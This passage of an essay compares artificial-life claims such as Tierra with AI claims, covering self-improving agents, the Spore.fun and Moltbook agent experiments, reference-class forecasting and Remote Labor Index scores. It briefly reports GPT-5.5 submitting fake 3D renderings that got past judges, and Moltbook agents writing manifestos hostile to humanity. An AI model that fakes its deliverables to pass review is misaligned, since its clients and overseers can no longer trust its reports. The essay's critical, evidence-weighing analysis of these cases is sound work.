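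A successor, *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), removes one of these limits by letting agents also rewrite the procedure that produces improvements. Across five runs, the typical score for predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper rose from 0 to 0.71. The starting score is misleading because the first agent failed only by answering in the wrong format. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the task scored 0.59, and the difference from 0.71 was not statistically significant.

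More interestingly, improvement procedures from this task and a robotics task also helped produce better agents for grading mathematics solutions, a task the procedures had never been used for. The older system's procedures did not transfer this way. *Hyperagents* also makes more careful claims than its predecessor, stating that the results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

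Other researchers report that searches driven by language models tend to narrow. *APEX* (2026) describes agents that learn from their own experience, improve early, and then stop finding new kinds of strategies. Average scores can stay high during this narrowing, so a chart of scores may not show it. *An important Bottleneck in LLM Optimizers* (2026) lists four other studies from the same year that found narrowing, in tasks from brainstorming to writing code for graphics chips.

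The knowledge that makes a language model good at changing code may be part of the cause of this narrowing. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) suggests that models may steer programs towards the standard forms common in their training data. Random mutation is wasteful, but it lacks this bias. *APEX* tries to prevent the narrowing by recording which strategies an agent has tried and directing it to others. If language models do pull programs towards familiar forms, these systems could plateau for a different reason from Tierra, which probably did so mainly because its world was too simple.

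### Spore.fun

One response to Tierra's plateau is to run digital organisms outside the laboratory. Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network did this in December 2024 with Spore.fun, whose rules allowed only AI to create new AI. Each agent used a language model to post on the social network X, and issued its own cryptocurrency token to pay for its computing. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent could produce offspring with slightly altered settings. If the token didn't reach that value in time, often about two weeks, the agent had to delete itself.

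In *Spore in the Wild*, Hu and Rong (2025) suggested that an open system like this might finally achieve open-ended evolution, because traders and other people would keep changing the environment. They studied 17,232 posts by the original agent, followed the agents' financial transactions, and interviewed two of the developers.

The original agent had 13 descendants: two in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By May 2025 only the original agent survived. This looks more like a brief boom than open-ended evolution, although the agents' income depended on a market that had also cooled.

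On Spore.fun, trading bots called snipers were buying up new tokens the moment they appeared, which ruined the offspring's finances. The developers changed the launch procedure twice in response. Hu and Rong compared this episode with the arms races in Tierra, although Tierra's creatures evolved their own defences. Hu and Rong acknowledged this problem and asked whether agents that need developers to protect them are really evolving in the wild.

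Hu and Rong's best example of novelty is the split between two agents with identical code, Adam and Eve. When a developer suggested letting people contribute to the design of the agents' offspring, Adam rejected the idea and Eve welcomed it. Hu and Rong attributed this to two weeks of different experiences and called it "cultural speciation". But a language model can give different answers to the same question by chance. A simple control would have been to ask many copies of Adam and Eve the same question with their memories erased. If the copies were just as divided, experience would not be needed to explain the split. Hu and Rong also wrote that the two lineages met standards from the work on activity statistics, but they gave no counts.

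### Moltbook

Moltbook, a much larger experiment, opened in late January 2026. It is a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents are supposed to post. People set up the agents and give them personalities, and the agents then visit the forum every few hours. More than 150,000 agents registered within three days. They discussed their own consciousness, founded a religion about crustaceans called Crustafarianism, and wrote manifestos declaring humanity obsolete. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity". Andrej Karpathy, a former head of AI at Tesla, called it one of the most incredible "sci-fi takeoff-adjacent things" he had seen.

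Much of this was misleading. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, reports that the security company Wiz found about 17,000 human accounts behind a claimed 1.5 million agents. A flaw also let people post as any agent. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots either traced back to human marketing accounts or showed posts that had never existed. These examples therefore reached the public through people with reasons to choose or invent them.

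Li used the timing of the agents' posts to try to measure how much people were directing them. An agent left to itself should post at fairly regular intervals, while a person might prompt it at any time. The measure is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2. Gaps of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 15.5 hours have the same average but give about 1.7.

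Li counted scores below 0.5 as autonomous and scores above 1 as a sign of human influence. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15% fell in the first group, 55% in the second and 30% between them. None of six topics that had attracted attention began with a clearly autonomous agent:

| Topic | Evidence about its origin |
|---|---|
| Consciousness, Crustafarianism, cryptocurrency promotion | The first agent to post had irregular timing |
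| Hostility to humanity | Unclear timing, but such posts became seven times rarer after a 44-hour shutdown |
| Stories about "my human" | Moltbook's own instructions suggested them |
| Secret languages | Unclear |

This is reasonable evidence against treating the famous posts as spontaneous, but the percentages are doubtful. Li had no agents known to be independent, and 82% of agents had posted too rarely to classify. Irregular timing can also occur without human involvement. An agent that woke every four hours and posted half the time, at random, would score about 0.7.

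The shutdown was meant to check the method, because agents had to log in again afterwards. But Li gives conflicting accounts of what followed. In one, the agents under human influence came back first because people had to reconnect them. In the other, the autonomous agents resumed before people got involved again.

Timing also can't show whether an agent was repeating its training text. Language models are trained on a lot of science fiction about conscious machines and hostile robots, so an agent might write about both even if nobody prompted it to. To find out how much the forum contributed, researchers could give the same agents the same instructions without letting them read each other's posts. If the isolated agents founded religions about as often as the agents on the forum did, interaction would explain very little of that behavior.

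The evidence on interaction is mixed. Li found that about 94% of comments replied directly to a post rather than to another comment. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated only about 1% of the time, compared with 20% to 30% in typical human networks. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) discusses whether Moltbook was largely a "thin simulacrum" of online human behaviour that looked like a social network but had little sustained conversation.

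*MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after receiving many upvotes. They also picked up the habits of particular communities, objected when others broke those habits, and drifted from the personalities people had given them. These changes are better evidence of interaction than a single odd post, though people watching the votes might have caused some of them. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found many of the statistical patterns of human forums, but these can't show whether the agents developed them together or learned them from human forums in their training text.

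Early and later studies reached different conclusions about whether the novelty would last. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (February 2026) found that the average content soon stabilized, while individual posts stayed varied and new words kept replacing old ones. *Looking for Something Weird to Happen* (Lai, Woemmel and colleagues, 2026) covered nearly five months and 13.5 million posts and comments. Among about 30,000 regularly active agents, each agent's output became less varied over the weeks, and agents became slightly more alike. The findings are compatible if the loss of variety was too slow to see in the first weeks, but the studies also used different measures.

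A minority of agents stayed novel. Lai and colleagues interviewed 11 owners and surveyed 53, and found that owners of the more novel agents tended to care about novelty, supply unusual material from their own lives, and change it when the agent became repetitive. Simply intervening more often made no clear difference. The study was observational, so the owners who cared most about novelty might also have differed in other ways, such as how well they set up their agents.

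Lai and colleagues cite a more direct test by Shiiku and colleagues, who compared AI-only networks with networks that mixed AI and people. The AI-only networks began creative but became less diverse with each round, while the mixed networks stayed creative and were the most diverse. This fits Hu and Rong's idea that a system needs outside input to keep producing novelty, but in this experiment people provided that input.

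## What artificial life can and cannot tell forecasters about AI

Someone who knows what happened to Tierra will probably be slower to believe that a society of AI agents is evolving without limit. That seems reasonable, but it is unclear whether the older record justifies a little extra doubt or something close to disbelief.

### Forecasting from similar cases

The standard way to use such a record is reference class forecasting, which starts from how similar cases turned out and only then considers the details of the new one. The idea comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. In *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), they distinguished singular information, which concerns the case itself (a new novel's plot and author), from distributional information, which concerns the outcomes of similar cases (the sales of other novels). They reported that people rely mainly on singular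 information, even when it is scanty and unreliable.

Suppose an editor loves a manuscript and expects it to sell 50,000 copies, while novels of that type sell 10,000 on average. The best forecast is 10,000 if the editor's past impressions had nothing to do with sales, and 50,000 if they were always right. Most editors are somewhere in between, and the worse their record, the closer the forecast should be to 10,000.

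The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg retells Kahneman's story of running into this problem himself. Kahneman had joined a team writing a school curriculum in Israel, and its members guessed that the work would take 18 to 30 months. When somebody asked the team's curriculum expert how long similar teams had needed, he said that about 40% had never finished and the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought that this team was slightly below average. They carried on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum. The expert had already known about the other teams when he made his own first guess, but he hadn't taken them into account.

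Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, described a way to forecast the outcomes of public works. The forecaster finds a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and places the new project in it. On average, rail projects had cost 45% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 34% more, and roads 20% more, and the forecasts had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg blamed both honest optimism and deliberate misrepresentation by people who wanted their projects approved. The method works the same way for either, so a forecaster need not decide whether a promoter is sincere. It can therefore be used for artificial life, where most researchers apparently believed their claims.

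There is decent evidence that the method helps. *Reference class forecasting* (Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 61 articles and found that the method usually forecast costs more accurately than conventional methods. One of the studies found that the method was more accurate than the alternatives only when the past projects were similar enough to the new one.

### One claim, many classes

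It is hard to decide what is "similar enough". An event can belong to various classes, and its probability can change depending on which one we use. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that all the main interpretations of probability have their own versions of this problem, though philosophers usually treat it as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency. Those interpretations include the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief, so a forecaster can't avoid the problem by calling the number a personal opinion.

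The claim that a network of language-model agents will keep inventing new strategies indefinitely belongs to several reference classes. It is a claim about open-ended evolution in software, about what neural networks can do and, if a company makes it, about that company's own product. These classes have different track records, and a forecaster cannot tell from the claim itself which one to use.

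Kahneman and Tversky saw the choice of reference class as a trade-off. The class of all hardcover novels is large, but most have little in common with the editor's manuscript. Other books by the same author are a closer match, but there may be only three, and the new one could easily do better or worse than all of them. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) says that choosing a class "involves both art and science". For a claim about language models, the broadest class might be every promise about a new technology. The narrowest would be earlier claims of emergence in language models, but most of those are too recent to have a settled outcome. Artificial life's claims fall between the two, and they are at least old enough for people to have debated them thoroughly.

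Some questions may have no useful reference class. Kahneman and Tversky called problems "essentially unique" when they had little or no relevant record, and gave the date of a cure for leukaemia as an example. Forecasting when AI will surpass people at everything looks more like forecasting that cure than forecasting for a railway. Flyvbjerg also admitted that his method can miss unprecedented outcomes, and that a good reference class is harder to find when the technology is unfamiliar.

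### What the six claims give

Even so, doing the calculation for artificial life shows how much the result depends on the choices. Of the six claims, one held up (the EQU result in Avida) and two failed (open-ended evolution in Tierra, and the edge of chaos). The other three are unsettled: that programs can be alive, that new organisms will arrive between 2040 and 2090, and that a statistical test can show open-ended evolution.

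With so few cases, the plain share of successes is a bad estimate. If none of five claims held, the plain share would be zero, and no new claim could ever be true. A common remedy is Laplace's rule of succession:

estimate = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past cases and k is the number that held. With no cases, the rule gives 50%, and each case then moves the estimate up or down.

| Claims counted | Held (k) | Cases (n) | Estimate |
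|---|---|---|---|
| All six, with unsettled claims as failures | 1 | 6 | 2/8 = 25% |
| Settled claims only | 1 | 3 | 2/5 = 40% |
| The five large claims, with unsettled claims as failures | 0 | 5 | 1/7 = 14% |
| The same five, adjusted for coming from one community | 0 | 1.67 | 1/3.67 = 27% |

The third row is probably the closest match for the grander claims about AI. It leaves out Avida because the claim about EQU was much more modest than the others.

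The last row includes an adjustment because the five claims were not independent. The people who made them went to the same meetings, read each other's drafts and shared assumptions, such as that life depends on organisation and not on material. If one of those assumptions was wrong, several claims could fail together, so five failures here are weaker evidence than five failures in unrelated fields. A standard correction divides the number of cases, n, by 1 + (n − 1)r, where r is the correlation between their outcomes. With r at 0.5, five cases count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.5), or 1.67. Nobody has measured r for artificial life. If it were 1, the five would count as a single case and the estimate would be 33%.

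How the unsettled claims are counted matters even more. Counting a forecast for 2040 to 2090 as a failure in 2026 is harsh. If all three unsettled claims eventually held, four of the six would have succeeded and the rule would give 5/8, or 63%. The same six claims can therefore support estimates from 14% to 63%.

Whichever row is used, the list also overrepresents failures, because researchers argue about a claim in print more often when something goes wrong. Suppose half of the field's large claims held, but a failed claim was four times as likely to be listed. Only a fifth of the listed claims would then have held. Getting a real base rate would be tedious but feasible. Somebody would have to go through the early conference proceedings, write down every claim definite enough to check, and have people score them without knowing what the scores were for.

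The percentages are therefore illustrations, and I wouldn't use any of them as a forecast. But they show when the older record matters. Suppose an experiment produces a result that is ten times as likely if the new claim is true as if it is false. A forecaster who started at 14% should move to 63%, and one who started at 40% should move to 87%. If the result is a hundred times as likely, they should move to 94% and 99%, and the remaining difference hardly matters. Artificial life's record should count most where there is little direct evidence, as with predictions about systems nobody has built. It should count for almost nothing when the question is whether an existing model can do a particular task, because people can test the model.

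The six cases may be more informative if we ask whether each claim shrank rather than whether it was true. Kahneman and Tversky noticed something similar about development projects in different technologies, which are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by the percentage they run over budget. The artificial life claims are much more alike by this measure, since five of the six shrank and only the 1990 forecast did not. Avida's is among the five because its creators' talk of unlimited complexity faded, although the EQU result held up. The rule of succession gives a 6/8, or 75%, chance that the next claim will shrink too. The selection problem applies here as well, but the pattern has already appeared in AI, where a Google team withdrew its idea that interaction between programs is an unusually powerful way to find replicators. A forecaster could reasonably expect the measured result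 in a new paper to hold up longer than the paper's interpretation of it.

### How alike are the two fields?

The most obvious similarity is the vocabulary. *Complexity, Artificial Life, and Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a personal account of the three fields, traces them all to the cybernetics of the 1940s and says that "emergence" probably caused most of the confusion about complexity in the 1980s and 1990s. Some people added to the confusion by calling a property emergent when it surprised them. Emergence in that sense measures ignorance and disappears once somebody understands the system. Researchers on language models have had similar arguments over the word, but the shared word is weak evidence that claims in the two fields will turn out the same way.

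A more telling similarity is that in both fields, vivid examples persuaded people before anyone had counted anything. These examples include Sims's struggling block creatures in 1994 and Moltbook's crustacean religion in 2026. Both fields also define their terms loosely. People stretched "alive" to cover computer viruses, they now call a system "open-ended" even if it slows down after a month, and they can argue indefinitely about whether something is AGI.

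AI's promoters seem to have more to gain from their claims than artificial life's promoters did. Langton and Ray got attention from their claims but, as far as anyone has shown, not much money, whereas AI companies depend on investors and customers who believe in the technology. Flyvbjerg thought that honest optimism best explains bad forecasts when organisational pressure is low, and that deliberate misrepresentation best explains them when it is high. If he is right, AI companies' claims may be less trustworthy than the artificial life record suggests.

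The main argument against the comparison is that AI models face many tests written by people other than their developers. In artificial life, Ray judged for himself whether Tierra was still producing anything new, and Channon tested his own system. One of the most demanding AI tests, the Remote Labor Index (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), gives AI agents 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, animation and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

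| Date | Agent or model | Projects done acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus (the best at the time) | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

These figures appear in a report by the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, *AI打工大排行* (2026). Nothing in artificial life improved like this on a fixed test that outsiders had set.

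Not all of the gain came from better models. In the July round, a second agent played a demanding client and sent work back for correction, and Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on each project while the other models could spend $50. The round also showed why people have to do the judging. AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 nearly threefold, according to 新智元. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted fake renderings, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D file and inspecting its geometry. The organisms that "played dead" in Avida similarly got past a careless test.

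Another difference is that users can test some claims about AI. People who pay for a language model to write code will notice when the code doesn't run, whereas nobody outside the research group lost anything if Tierra stopped evolving. But users aren't good judges of every claim. Players of *Creatures* mourned their norns, the game's simulated animals, and their grief was no evidence that the norns had been alive. Likewise, people's feeling that a chatbot is conscious is no evidence that it is.

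The third difference is that language models have kept improving as developers have added data and computing power. When Ray ran Tierra for longer, he got more of the same kinds of creature, and a bigger, more varied network gave him one extra cell type. The essay *Artificial Life, Artificial Intelligence* suggests a reason for the difference: artificial life "had evolution, but not enough world". Language models have learned from an enormous amount of text, code and images that people made while dealing with the real world.

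This is a good argument against expecting AI to stop inventing for the same reason Tierra did. It doesn't show that AI won't stop for another reason. Tierra also looked inventive before it stopped, and searches driven by language models already tend to narrow.

### Neural networks, the rival class

A forecaster in the early 1970s looking for an AI approach that overpromised could have picked neural networks. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt had built perceptrons, networks of simple units that learned by adjusting the strength of their connections. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a mathematical study of their limits. Its arguments applied to networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, drew on interviews with researchers from both camps and found that the book was widely taken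 to show that the whole approach was not worth pursuing.

David Block, who was on Rosenblatt's side, complained in a 1970 review that the machine in the book was "not at all what a Perceptron enthusiast would consider a typical Perceptron", and that the potential of networks with more layers was mostly unexplored. His review made little difference, because the main military funder of AI research had already chosen the rival symbolic approach, in which programs manipulate symbols according to rules. Rosenblatt spent his last years on a perceptron called Tobermory, which was supposed to detect a mouse running across the room and announce it out loud. He had very little money left when he died in 1971.

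Researchers reopened the question in the late 1980s, about twenty years later, after finding a practical way to train networks with several layers. Today's language models are networks of this kind, and models that can see and speak routinely do what Rosenblatt wanted Tobermory to do.

Olazaran (1996), *A Sociological-Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, argued that the official story, in which Minsky and Papert showed that further progress was impossible, was a product of the rise of symbolic AI. This probably gives too little weight to the technical obstacles. Nobody in 1970 had a good way to train several layers, as Olazaran reports, and the computers of the time were far too slow for anything like a language model. His 1991 thesis goes further and treats technical superiority as the result of winning a controversy, never the cause, which is hard to reconcile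 with how well neural networks now work. But his main finding, that people stretched a proof about one layer into a verdict on all neural networks, depends on neither argument.

Tierra's plateau is good evidence about a small program with a simple world running on 1990s computers, but much weaker evidence about digital evolution in general.

For a claim about language models, neural networks are at least as natural a reference class as artificial life, and they suggest the opposite conclusion. With this one case, the rule of succession gives a 2/3, or 67%, chance of success. In 1975 it would have given 1/3, because neural networks still looked like a failure. A single case is a very poor basis for a forecast, and this one also has a selection problem, because we remember neural networks for their recovery. Historians have written less about approaches that were dismissed and never recovered.

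### Questions for a new claim

Since the base rates are so loose, it seems more useful to look at how particular claims went wrong (or right) and check new ones for the same features. Five questions cover most of the cases:

1. What result would show that the claim is false? Nobody could name one for the claim that programs can be alive, so it is still open after almost forty years.
2. What happens without the supposed cause? Lenski and colleagues took away the rewards for simpler functions, and none of 50 populations evolved EQU. People who marvelled at Moltbook's religion had no isolated agents to compare it with.
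3. Does the result survive another team and another measure? Packard's rules gathered at the edge of chaos, but Mitchell and colleagues' rules did not.
4. How many attempts are missing from the account? The collection of surprises in digital evolution had no place for experiments in which nothing surprising happened.
5. How far does the claim reach beyond the data? Ray watched Tierra for at most a few billion steps and announced evolution without a stopping point.

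Someone might conclude from the July 2026 scores on the Remote Labor Index that AI agents have acquired the ability to do freelance computer work to a professional standard. They could do almost none of it in October 2025, so the ability would be emergent in nearly the sense researchers use, except that the comparison is between dates instead of model sizes.

This claim could turn out to be false, since the judges can reject an agent's work, and they rejected about 84% of Fable 5's. The fixed list of projects also limits selective reporting. Export controls interrupted the testing of Fable 5 after 218 of the 240 projects, but counting the other 22 as failures would have lowered its score only from 16.1% to 14.6%.

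The cause of the improvement is less clear, because developers changed the models, the surrounding software and the budgets over the same months. The scores alone can't show how much each contributed. The improvement may also have been less sudden than it looks, because a client accepts or rejects a whole project. If a typical project had 20 independent requirements, an agent whose chance of meeting each one rose from 83% to 91% would go from completing about 2.5% of projects to about 15%. The ability is no less real, but measuring success on individual requirements might have given some warning.

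In a separate test, the research organisation Epoch AI gave six models, including a newer version of Fable, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026). The two results are compatible, because an agent can do some separate projects acceptably and still be too unreliable to employ. But they support a narrower claim than the original one, namely that in July 2026 the best agent tested could do about one in six self-contained freelance projects well enough for a client. Neither result shows that agents could replace the people who do those projects.

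Forecasters also can't simply extend the trend, because the top score rose more than sixfold between October 2025 and July 2026, and another rise of that size would take it past 100%. Even so, the narrower claim is much better supported than Ray's was in 1991, and forecasters would be wrong to discount it heavily because of Tierra.

### What a mistake costs

How much forecasters should doubt a claim also depends on what happens if the doubt is wrong. Cantarelli and colleagues describe a study of 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. Reference class forecasting would have stopped some dams that lost money, but also some that were worth building, and overall it would not have improved the projects' economic performance.

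With AI the stakes can be much more lopsided. Let M be the cost of dismissing an ability that turns out to be real, and F the cost of preparing for one that doesn't exist. If p is the probability that the ability is real, preparing is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

Suppose somebody reports that a new model can break into hospital computer systems, and that ignoring a true report would be 20 times as bad as preparing for a false one. Preparing then makes sense if the probability that the report is true is above 1/21, or about 5%. Every estimate in the table of artificial life claims is higher than that, so using 14% or 40% leads to the same decision. An investor who would lose as much by wrongly believing a claim as by wrongly doubting it should act on the claim only if its probability is above 50%. All four estimates are below that, so this investor should wait for direct evidence.

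Software can also be dangerous even if the grand claims about it are false. A computer virus can wipe a disk whether or not it is alive, and an agent could do a great deal of damage long after it had stopped evolving anything new. The artificial life record is mostly about grand claims, so it is a poor reason to worry less about specific abilities.

This argument can go too far, because with a large enough M the formula would justify preparing for almost anything, and the numbers people put into it are usually guesses. False alarms waste preparation, and people who have heard several are slower to respond to the next. Believing in an ability that a system lacks can also be dangerous. A company that trusted AI judges to check AI work, for example, would have accepted a lot of bad work from GPT-5.5.

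Testing is usually the easiest way to reduce the uncertainty, since a good test can change the probability much more than any base rate can. But a model that scores zero may still have some of the ability, either because the scoring gives no credit for near misses or because a little extra training would bring it out. Testers should therefore try hard to draw out a dangerous ability before anyone concludes that the model lacks it.
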